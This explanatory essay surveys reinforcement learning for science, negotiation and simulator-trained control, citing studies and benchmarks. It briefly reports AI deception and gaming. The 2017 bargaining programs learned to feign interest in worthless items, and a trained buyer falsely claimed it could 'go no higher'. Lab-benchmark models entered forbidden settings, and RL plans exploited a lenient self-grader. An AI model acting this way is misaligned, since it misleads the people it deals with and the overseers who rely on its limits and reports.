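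On the problems that required writing out a molecule, ether0 beat general-purpose language models and four human contractors, who had a drawing program but could not look anything up. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. Its efficiency with data may matter more. After training on 46,000 reactions, ether0 predicted products correctly 70% of the time. Molecular Transformer, a specialised program, reached 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000, and when Narayanan and colleagues retrained it on their own collection of about 60,000, it stayed below 30%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Molecular Transformer, which was trained only on reactions, whereas ether0 started from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

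RL also caused ether0 to lose much of its ability to hold a conversation, and its developers don't expect it to do well on inorganic chemistry. Training favoured molecules with undesirable fragments, which the rewards had not penalised. The team removed such answers from the imitation data and later added a bonus for better molecules.

Periodic Labs, a company co-founded by former OpenAI vice-president Liam Fedus, generates training data in its own laboratory. In September 2026 it released Periodic Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters that it had trained further on this data. Neon interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal how atoms are arranged in a material, and Periodic says it outscored GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark. BenchFlow called Neon the only large example it could find of RL for agents that used a laboratory's own data.

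Fedus gives good reasons for making new records. Published measurements are noisy, and papers leave out details that affect the result. Papers also report almost no failures, so training a model only on papers leaves out most failed experiments.

### Learning from experiments as they happen

Neon's task is to read measurements. An AI system that chooses the next experiment has a harder task, because no recorded answer exists for an experiment nobody has tried. The system can be trained on the results as they come in, which changes its parameters, or a finished model can use the results to plan without further training. Press accounts of "AI scientists" often blur the two.

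*ProTEUS* (2026) trains a model on new laboratory results, although not with RL. The model predicts how mutations will affect a protein, and the laboratory makes and measures the most promising variants. The measurements update the predictions before the next round. For two enzymes, the method found variants more than ten times as active as the natural protein while testing no more than 100 sequences.

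In *WeightLoop*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI models write a program that turns prediction errors directly into small changes to a predictor's parameters. They tested it by replaying published experiments, revealing the results in batches as if they were new. In one set of tests, the model chose 100 genes to investigate and was scored on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the best possible choice. With updates from GPT-6 Astra's program, the score rose from 0.191 to 0.207 on one task and from 0.162 to 0.186 on another. On a third, it rose from 0.010 to 0.039, still close to random.

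Much more of the recent work uses models that have already been trained. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed ways to improve a chemical reaction. Chemists chose four of its highest-ranked ideas, and a laboratory system called Maria AI ran thousands of experiments on them. One idea, adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, improved the reaction and surprised the chemists, according to OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction*. GPT-5.4 received the results as text.

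Language models can use the experimental results they read. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) found that several families of language models made better choices of which genes to test when they saw the outcomes of earlier rounds. The agent in *LabApprentice* (2026) keeps a growing store of programs and tools for running laboratory equipment. After each step, it records what it thinks has happened and checks this against a balance, camera or other instrument. The method in *LabEvolver* (2026) also learns from stored experience without training, on tasks such as pouring liquids and adjusting acidity with a robot. Both laboratory systems get feedback at every step, not only when the experiment ends. These studies don't show whether RL would improve with more compute, because none of them uses RL.

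Trained models are still unreliable in the laboratory. AI Scientists' Last Exam is a benchmark that connects models to automated equipment to run real experiments, such as mixing colours to match a target. In the first round, 4,079 experiments at two sites took 46,626 minutes. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models that completed every part, with 41.19 points out of 100. No model met all the safety requirements, and in one test nearly all of them entered a range of settings they had been told to avoid. When a pipetting machine drifted, the models adjusted for the error but seldom suggested recalibrating it. The organisers hope to turn the benchmark into a training environment where models would do most of their practice on a simulated copy of each site.

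### What 1.6 million experiments would cost

A modest academic RL run by Cheng and colleagues in 2026 took 200 training steps, each with 512 prompts and 16 answers to every prompt:

200 × 512 × 16 = 1,638,400 graded answers.

A program can easily grade 1.64 million short answers, but a laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day would need about four and a half years to run that many experiments. At the average pace in AI Scientists' Last Exam, 11.4 minutes per experiment, the equipment would need about 36 years, though more machines would shorten this. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the cost of a single biological experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $100 each, the total would be $164 million.

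Laboratories work with far less data. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) simulates a realistic project that starts with 96 measurements and adds 96 in each of six rounds, for a total of 672. The academic run used over 2,400 times as many.

The usual reply is that recorded data, simulation and more efficient learning all reduce the need for new experiments. One recorded measurement can be used to grade any number of attempts at the same question. If Cheng and colleagues had only asked the model to predict measured results, the 16 answers to each prompt would have shared one measurement, and the run would have needed at most 102,400 experiments, or about 102 days' work. Tan and colleagues found that repeating each mathematics problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm. If that also held for laboratory questions, 4,096 measurements would be enough,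 which is about four days' work. The saving disappears when the model designs something new, such as a molecule, because each different design needs its own test.

Simulators can test designs that nobody has made. DeepMind, for example, trained a controller for the plasma in a fusion reactor mostly in a simulator. But the results are only as good as the simulator, and Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, consider it infeasible to build an accurate one for medicine. Periodic Labs plans to test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators and send only the best to the laboratory. Fedus says the company began with materials partly because good simulators already exist for many of them.

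More efficient learning is the least certain of the three. ether0 and ProTEUS both did well with little data, but ether0 benefited from extensive pretraining, and ProTEUS solved a narrow problem in which every measurement provides information about similar proteins. Neither result shows that a general model could learn to plan research from a few hundred experiments.

For now, scientists seem to have more ideas than they can test. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the UK and the US, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers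 recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

Nearly half of the survey respondents who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. Codreanu explained in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that computational fields can go from hypothesis to result without leaving the computer, whereas in physical fields the check is often the experiment itself. The survey covered the use of AI, not its training, but it points to the same shortage of capacity to check results. A model trained to produce more hypotheses would lengthen the queue at the laboratories whose experiments also have to supply its training rewards.

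### Grading the plan instead of the experiment

An experienced supervisor can often spot a bad research plan before anyone carries it out. Goel and colleagues tried to turn such criticism into a reward. They used an AI model to extract a research goal and a rubric of ten things a good plan should include from each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Its rubric required, among other things, that the method be fully automatic and able to decide when to stop making changes.

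The model in training, a version of Qwen with 30 billion parameters, received only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model, which also had the rubric, graded the plan. A rubric item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus a penalty for exceeding the length limit. The limit was necessary because longer plans satisfied more items and AI judges tend to rate them higher anyway.

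To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, and the whole exercise took 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and rated them 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31. The improvement was uneven:

| Question to the experts | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
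| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated, and the grader missed much of the added complexity. The grader, a copy of the model, rated the plans as increasingly cheap and efficient, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated them as getting worse in this respect. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also diverged, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. A developer at the frontier would have no stronger model to use for this check and would need people to judge when to stop.

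Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% is a prediction of results, not a measurement. The evidence is even weaker for medicine and other sciences, where only AI judges graded the plans. They reported relative improvements of 12% to 22%. On the machine-learning plans, a panel of such judges agreed only modestly with the human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the two plans in a pair were equally likely to win, this would mean agreement on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

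Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found similar weakness on a larger scale. 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI models had generated from the scientists' recent papers, and leading models agreed only weakly with the ratings. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Such a model could supply quick rewards in fields without a checker. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued likely truth above novelty, so RL on their ratings would probably teach a model to propose safe, familiar research.

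## Negotiation: when the reward depends on other people

A negotiating program can practise against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did, so it doesn't face the shortage of experiments that limits RL in science. But while this practice prepares a chess program for any opponent, it may prepare a negotiating program only for its own copies, because a good offer depends on what the other side expects and will accept.

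### Why a chess player can train alone

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Theorists analyse such games by looking for a Nash equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), this is a set of strategies that are best responses to one another, so nobody gains by changing alone. In the equilibrium for rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each shape a third of the time. Someone who always shows rock against such a player will, on average, win, lose and draw equally often, and no other strategy does better.

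The same protection exists in every two-player zero-sum game. If Anna and Ben are playing equilibrium strategies and Ben switches to another, he can't gain, because his old strategy was already a best response to Anna's. Since his gains are her losses, she can't lose from the switch. Her strategy therefore does at least as well against any opponent as against Ben's equilibrium strategy, even if she knows nothing about the opponent. But she may win by less than a player who had studied the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, she only breaks even against someone who always shows rock.

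In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays rock loses to a copy that has learned paper, which loses to scissors, and so on in circles. With a suitable learning rule, the average strategy over all these stages approaches the equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough compute and memory. The paper adds that once players can gain by cooperating, even infinite compute doesn't guarantee that a program trained by self-play will do well with people.

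### Ten items and two conventions

In the Nash demand game, a seller and a buyer each claim some of ten items without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to ten or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Each of the eleven exact splits, from 10 and 0 to 0 and 10, is an equilibrium, because a player who claims more than their part of the split gets nothing. Wagner notes that bargaining models almost always have infinitely many equilibria, and that there is no immediate reason to expect learning to settle on the fair one.

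Suppose one population of learners trains until its sellers always claim 7 and its buyers 3. Another population trains separately until everyone claims 5. Then they meet:

| Seller from | Buyer from | Claims | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-and-3 population | 7-and-3 population | 7 and 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5-and-5 population | 5-and-5 population | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7-and-3 population | 5-and-5 population | 7 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
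| 5-and-5 population | 7-and-3 population | 5 and 3 | 5 | 3 |

When paired with the partner from its own training run, no player could have earned more by making a different claim. When players from different runs are paired, one pair earns nothing and the other leaves two items unclaimed. This couldn't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium strategy from one run does as well against an equilibrium strategy from another run as against one from its own.

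More self-play training doesn't help. A seller that tries claiming 5 in self-play gets 5 instead of 7, so every update pushes it back towards 7. Knowing the partner would help. A seller choosing between claiming 7 and claiming 5 should claim 7 only if it is more than 5/7, or 71%, sure that the buyer will claim 3. Self-play provides no information about that, because the seller trains only with the learner's own buyers.

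### A bargaining program that people walked away from

Facebook researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to divide a few books, hats and balls by typing messages to each other, in a study titled *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Each worker had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations and trained a small neural network to imitate them.

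The team then improved the imitator with RL on 4,086 simulated conversations with a frozen copy of itself, rewarding it for the points it won. They had tried letting both copies learn, but the copies' language drifted away from human language because they only had to understand each other and the reward didn't favour English. Even with a frozen partner, the team added an update on human conversations after every four RL updates to limit the drift.

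They also tested a version that planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages. People who took part believed that they were talking to other people. The scores count a failed negotiation as zero:

| Program | Against the imitator: program v partner | Against people: program v person | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 v 5.5 | 4.7 v 5.8 | 76.5% |
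| RL | 7.1 v 4.2 | 4.3 v 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 v 5.1 | 5.2 v 5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL and planning | 8.3 v 4.2 | 4.6 v 4.2 | 57.2% |

RL raised the program's score by 1.7 points against the imitator but lowered it by 0.4 against people. With people, the RL program outscored the imitator only in conversations that ended in a deal, averaging 6.4 points against 6.2, although Lewis and colleagues describe it as the better negotiator with people. It reached fewer deals because it bargained harder, often by rephrasing the same demand. The imitator tended to give in to this, but people often preferred to take nothing.

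The programs also learned to show interest in an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Nobody had designed this tactic. The programs learned it because it earned points, and the reward measured only points.

### Diplomacy without talk

Researchers can change the number of players in the board game Diplomacy while keeping almost everything else the same. In the standard game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, writing their orders secretly and revealing them together. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so progress depends on temporary alliances. In the "no-press" version, the players exchange no messages and must infer one another's intentions from moves. A two-player version, France against Austria, is zero-sum.

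*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how far self-play alone could go. Its program, DORA, started from random play and used no human games. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% of the points over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. That average was adjusted to reduce the effect of luck.

Even there, DORA only approximated an equilibrium. When the team trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of DORA, that program won about 90% of games. The guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, and a program can be stronger than every human opponent and still be some distance from one.

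Seven equally good players would each average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, averaged 11.0%. One SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1%. The team then trained DORA a second time with the same method and put one copy from each run among six from the other. The lone copies averaged 7.5% and 3.2%. This is the same problem as in the ten-item game. Each run had found a way of cooperating that worked well among its own copies and badly with other agents.

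Cooperation causes more of the trouble than the number of players does. Self-play from scratch had already produced a superhuman program for six-player poker, where players have few chances to help one another.

### Staying close to human play

The 2022 study repaired the method by charging the learner for departing from human behaviour. The team first trained a network to imitate human games. During self-play, each player then maximised

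u − λ × D

where u is the expected game result, D measures how far the player's choices lie from the imitator's, and λ sets the price of the distance. The best policy under this rule chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(how often people choose it) × e^(u/λ).

In the ten-item game, suppose that people in the seller's position claim 5 90% of the time and 7 the other 10%, and that the current buyer would accept either. With λ at 5, the seller claims 7 about 14% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ at 0.5, it claims 7 about 86% of the time. But the learner never chooses an action that people never take, however large the reward, because that action's human frequency is zero. The repair therefore gives up some of what makes self-play valuable in chess, where a program can discover moves that no person would have tried.

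The team trained its new program, Diplodocus, with a mixture of players, some strongly tied to human play and others only loosely. The finished program assumed that its opponents were such a mixture, but it chose its own moves mainly to win. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people who didn't know which player it was, 62 people took part. The ranks are among the 43 participants with at least five games:

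| Program | How it trained | Average score | Elo rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, tied more closely to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, tied more loosely on average | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, and the margins of error are three to four points, so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, and a separate test gives one reason for it. As training continued, programs without the penalty became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High grew stronger and stayed accurate. DORA used its extra compute to get better at a style of play that only its copies used.

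### Cicero's forty games

Meta's Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players bargain privately in writing before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes its two main parts. A planning module chooses the moves, using networks trained by self-play with a penalty for straying from human behaviour. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games, writes messages to fit the plan. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

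Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who were not told which games included an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero's language model learned entirely by imitation, however, because simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation. RL improved only the choice of moves. The team kept the messages largely honest by tying them to Cicero's planned moves. Cicero evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn, not by how they might affect its relationship with another player later in the game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most games, but found that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. Its victories are good evidence that RL anchored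 to human play works with people, but they provide little evidence about using RL to train dialogue.

### Language models that bargain with language models

Since then, researchers have applied RL to the words as well. They start from a model pretrained on a large amount of human text, which makes it less likely to drift into a private language, but the model still practices with programs rather than people.

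Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model as a buyer of everyday products. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and a program stopped it from selling below its cost. The buyer's reward for a deal was

(budget − price)/|budget − cost|.

If the buyer could spend $50, the item cost the seller $30 and they agreed on $35, the buyer's reward was the $15 saved divided by the $20 gap between budget and cost, or 0.75. Walking away earned zero, and the buyer lost a full point for offering more than the budget. If the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, any deal earned a negative reward, so the right result was no deal.

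The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Between training rounds 12 and 20, its offers became so low that sellers walked away. It then raised its opening offers, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of possible deals. In one test with a budget of $56, the untrained model paid all $56. The trained model opened at $10 and got the item for $30 after writing that it could "go no higher".

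On products it had not seen, the trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.77 and closed 92% of deals with the familiar seller. Against a seller run by GPT-5.4, a stronger model from another company, its average fell to 0.41 and its deal rate to 75%. Much of the fall reflects a tougher seller, because GPT-5.4's own average as a buyer also fell, from 0.40 to 0.18. The trained model's lead over its untrained version shrank only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.68. But GPT-5.4 still closed over 91% of its deals as a buyer, while the trained model lost deals it would have closed with the familiar seller. The 2017 RL program lost deals with people in a similar way, and to a greater extent.

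In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) come closest to asking how such gains scale. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. Buyer and seller valued the terms differently, so both could gain if each conceded terms it valued less in return for terms it valued more. The reward was the seller's result on a scale from 0 to 1, or −0.3 for no deal, with small deductions for badly formatted or very long negotiations. The sellers trained against two OpenAI models. In testing, each seller had the same 1,152 negotiations with two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

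| Size (effective parameters) | Gain from RL at the standard learning rate | Gain at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5 billion | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12 billion | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31 billion | +0.078 | +0.080 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model. In the middle column, larger models gain more, which looks like the start of a scaling law, but the pattern mostly disappears in the last column. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each size only once, and the model design changes between 4.5 and 12 billion parameters, so they sensibly did not fit a scaling law. They know of no study that has fitted one for language models on a task with several parties. It is not yet known whether the scaling curve from games carries over to negotiation.

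Their other results show how much a seller's gains can depend on its practice buyers. When they trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate, its average score rose by 0.050, but most of the gain came against GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from the same family as those buyers. Testing against GPT-5.6-Terra alone would have greatly overstated the improvement.

The larger sellers also learned to open with a detailed proposal. At the tripled rate, the 31-billion-parameter model named terms in its first message in nearly every negotiation, up from 26% before training. Tabacof and Joglekar note that other researchers have found that model buyers favour the first proposal they receive. The tactic may work less well on a person who is used to ignoring the asking price.

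Every buyer in this study was a language model, and so was every seller in Liu and colleagues' tests. The 2017 experiment remains the clearest direct test of whether RL gains against a model carry over to people, and in that experiment they did not. That program was tiny and had learned English from fewer than 6,000 conversations, so a modern model might do better, but this would need to be tested.

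### Persuasion, tested on people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This held even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

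The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more than personalisation or model size.

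These experiments show that finished AI systems can persuade people, but they compare AI with human persuaders, not a model before and after RL, so they don't measure how much of the skill came from reward. Persuasion is also easier than negotiation in one respect, because a listener who changes their mind gives up nothing at that moment, whereas a buyer has to pay any higher price they accept and can refuse it out of annoyance.

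### What the reward should count

The 2017 results rank the same four programs differently depending on what a reward counts. The table uses their conversations with people:

| Program | Points per completed deal | Points per negotiation | Both sides' points per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.2 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| RL | 6.4 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Planning | 7.1 | 5.2 | 10.6 |
| RL and planning | 8.0 | 4.6 | 8.8 |

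The program that combined RL and planning ranks first on the terms of its completed deals, third when failed negotiations are included, and last when the other side's points are added too.

Price belongs in the reward because it is exact and immediately available, but the reward should compare it with what the negotiator could get elsewhere. Tabacof and Joglekar scored failing to reach a deal below even the worst possible contract, which suits a seller with no other customers. Liu and colleagues gave their buyer zero for walking away and a negative reward for a bad purchase, so it had a reason to leave. A company needs to decide which of these describes its situation before training starts.

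The reward also has to balance price against reaching agreement. Rewarding price alone produces a stubborn program like the one from 2017, and rewarding agreement alone produces one that accepts any offer. Tabacof and Joglekar report that when Bergemann and colleagues trained two language models to haggle over a single price, RL restored the agreement rate but reduced the gains from each deal.

In a simulation, a program knows both parties' private values, so the reward can easily include the other side's result. This would change what counts as progress. At the standard learning rate, about 93% of the 31-billion-parameter seller's gain on completed deals came out of the buyer's share, and the total for both sides rose by only 0.005, too little to distinguish from zero. At triple that rate, the total rose by 0.042, because the seller had learned to find better trades as well as to claim more.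 A reward based only on the seller's share would treat both kinds of improvement the same way.

When a model negotiates with real people, the developer does not know how much they privately value each term of a deal, so the practical substitute is to ask whether they are satisfied. Their ratings are a proxy reward, and a persuasive model could raise them by making people feel good about a poor deal. Satisfaction ratings are therefore safer as a check on a trained negotiator than as its main reward, unless the developer can also compare the terms with those that other customers received.

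The relationship after a deal may matter most and is the hardest part to reward. Suppose a seller can earn 8 from a customer who never returns, or 6 per purchase from one who has a 75% chance of returning after each purchase. The loyal customer makes four purchases on average and brings in 24. RL that rewards only a single negotiation would still favour the 8. None of the studies above that trained a program to bargain included a second meeting with the same partner. Developers could simulate a series of deals with a customer who remembers the earlier ones, but the simulated customer would have to take offence, forgive and leave much as real customers do.

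## Simulators: how faithful the practice environment must be

A learner that practises on simulated customers picks up whatever works on them, including habits that would fail with real ones. The same risk arises with simulated websites, robots and fusion reactors. But some controllers trained entirely in simulation have worked on the real machine without further practice, so a simulator can be good enough even if it is somewhat unrealistic.

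### Three properties that chess combines

Fidelity is how closely a practice environment behaves like the setting where the system will work. Replayability combines two advantages of a closed game, exact resets and many parallel copies. Stability means that the environment responds in the same way from one month to the next, so lessons from early in training remain true later. A chess program has all three. Elsewhere, an environment can have any one of them without the other two:

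| Setting | Fidelity | Replayability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live online shop | Yes, it is the real thing | No, orders ship and the shop blocks swarms of bots | No, pages, prices and stock change |
| A customer played by a language model that its developer keeps updating | No, real customers are less patient | Yes, thousands of conversations can restart at any point | No, each update changes its behaviour |
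| A single mock kitchen for a robot | No, real kitchens differ from it | No, somebody has to put the dishes back | Yes, it can stay the same for years |

Fidelity matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a simulator responds exactly as reality would in 99.9% of steps, whatever the learner does. In a task of 30 steps, the chance that at least one response differs is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. In a task of 318 steps, the average for one leading model in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, it is about 27%. An attempt that gets the same responses ends in the same way, so the learner's real and simulated success rates can differ by at most these amounts. They usually differ by less, because many discrepancies are harmless. But no simulator is equally accurate everywhere, and training draws the learner towards situations where the simulator's errors help it succeed.

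### A thousand agents at one checkout

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that replayability matters as much as a checkable reward. His example is computer use, in which a model operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It seems easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item, yet computer use had improved more slowly than coding and mathematics. Patel's explanation is that a field must also be "grindable". A thousand coding agents can each work in an identical container, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents rehearsing the same purchase. Models need this much rehearsal because they learn far less than a person from each attempt. Patel expected rapid progress once coding models could build faithful copies of common applications.

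Computer use has since caught up on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), above-human scores on it have been reported for several leading models, and *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 80.5% for a model with only 27 billion parameters.

Longer tasks are much harder. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of these tasks, although it earned 54.8% of the available credit for intermediate steps. It operated the software well but lost track of the user's constraints and missed messages that arrived partway through. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for the model of that name, and TechRadar listed Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026)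 notes that OpenAI ran its test internally on a subset of the tasks. OpenAI's figure may also include partial credit, in which case it should be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8%.

Cloned applications test Patel's explanation more directly. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 94 imitation web applications that a program can inspect, reset and fill with new data, then added 16 desktop programs and 32,112 tasks. One AI agent prepared each task's starting state and a correct final state. Another wrote the scoring program without seeing the first agent's scripts, so that the score would depend on the task rather than on the first agent's solution.

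The team trained two models with RL on about 10,900 of the tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a 35-billion-parameter model rose from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a 397-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 72.6%. The smaller model had first imitated successful attempts by a stronger one, but imitation alone left it at about 53%, so the improvement came from RL. When the team trained the smaller model on sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest set gave the highest peak, and the two smaller runs levelled off nearer the starting score. The team trained each model only once at full size, so chance may account for part of the differences.

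Wang and colleagues also present the variety of applications as a separate way to improve an agent, but their evidence is weaker and comes from imitation learning, not RL. Going from 10 applications to 80 with the same 3,000 recorded attempts helped modestly, and doubling the attempts to 6,000 helped considerably more. They did not try 6,000 attempts on the original 10 applications, which would have shown whether extra data could replace variety.

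On WebArena, whose websites differ from the imitations, the two models gained only 3.7 and 2.0 percentage points. One reason may be that the imitations leave out login procedures, links to outside services, network delays, rate limits and rare server failures.

In a smaller study, *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own successful attempts at tasks on 97 cloned sites. This method is simpler than full RL because the model learns nothing from its failures. The model's success rate on 220 tasks on live websites rose from 13.2% to 20.5%. Skills learned on clones can therefore carry over to the live web, although this model still failed about four in five tasks there.

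These results support Patel's prediction better than his diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out that real desktop programs rarely provide a reliable signal that a task is complete. A person can see that the right item is in the basket, but a training program may have no way to check. Whoever builds a clone can check its database directly, so cloning provides both a trustworthy reward and unlimited replays. The gains therefore can't show whether a lack of trustworthy rewards or a lack of replays had been holding computer use back.

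Even so, developers routinely clone websites and applications. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs websites and then trains one model with RL on desktop and web tasks together. The agents in *RecreationWorld* (2026) study a running application and rebuild it, and the recordings become training data for both coding and computer use. Patel had suggested this combination.

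### Plasma in a simulator, then in a tokamak

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in simulation to control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network read the machine's magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. On the real machine, it held the plasma in a range of shapes without any further training.

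To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, the team gave the simulator realistic sensor noise, delays and power supplies. They also varied hard-to-measure quantities, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, between episodes so that the network could not depend on any single value. They penalised the network for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, which stopped it from exploiting the simulator's errors.

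Feedback helped too. A controller that measures the plasma thousands of times a second can correct small errors before they add up, so the estimate of how errors accumulate over long office tasks is too pessimistic for plasma control. An office agent may not get a chance to correct a mistake such as submitting the wrong expense claim.

The controller worked at the first attempt, but *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), from DeepMind and the TCV team, reports that RL still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional feedback control, including lower accuracy and long training for each new task. The team raised accuracy and shortened training, and new experiments on TCV agreed with the simulations.

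Other groups have adopted the approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller for a larger American tokamak, trained in a simulator that models the plasma's pressure and temperature as well as its magnetic field. The network works directly from raw sensor signals, whereas existing methods first calculate the plasma's shape. That calculation takes one or two milliseconds, and instabilities can grow in that time. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar work for tokamaks in China and South Korea.

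### Robots that practise under many kinds of physics

Robots are harder to simulate than plasma in one respect, because they touch things. Whether a finger slips depends on friction, wear and the exact point of contact, and a policy can easily come to rely on details the simulator gets wrong. Agents trained in games have the same weakness. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* notes that shifting the colours or positions on the screen can make them ineffective.

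Domain randomisation makes such changes part of the training. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in simulations that varied the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties, and widened the ranges as the policy improved. No single simulation had to be accurate, as long as reality fell within those ranges. The method made a crude simulator useful, but the real hand was still unreliable. It solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns and only 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26.

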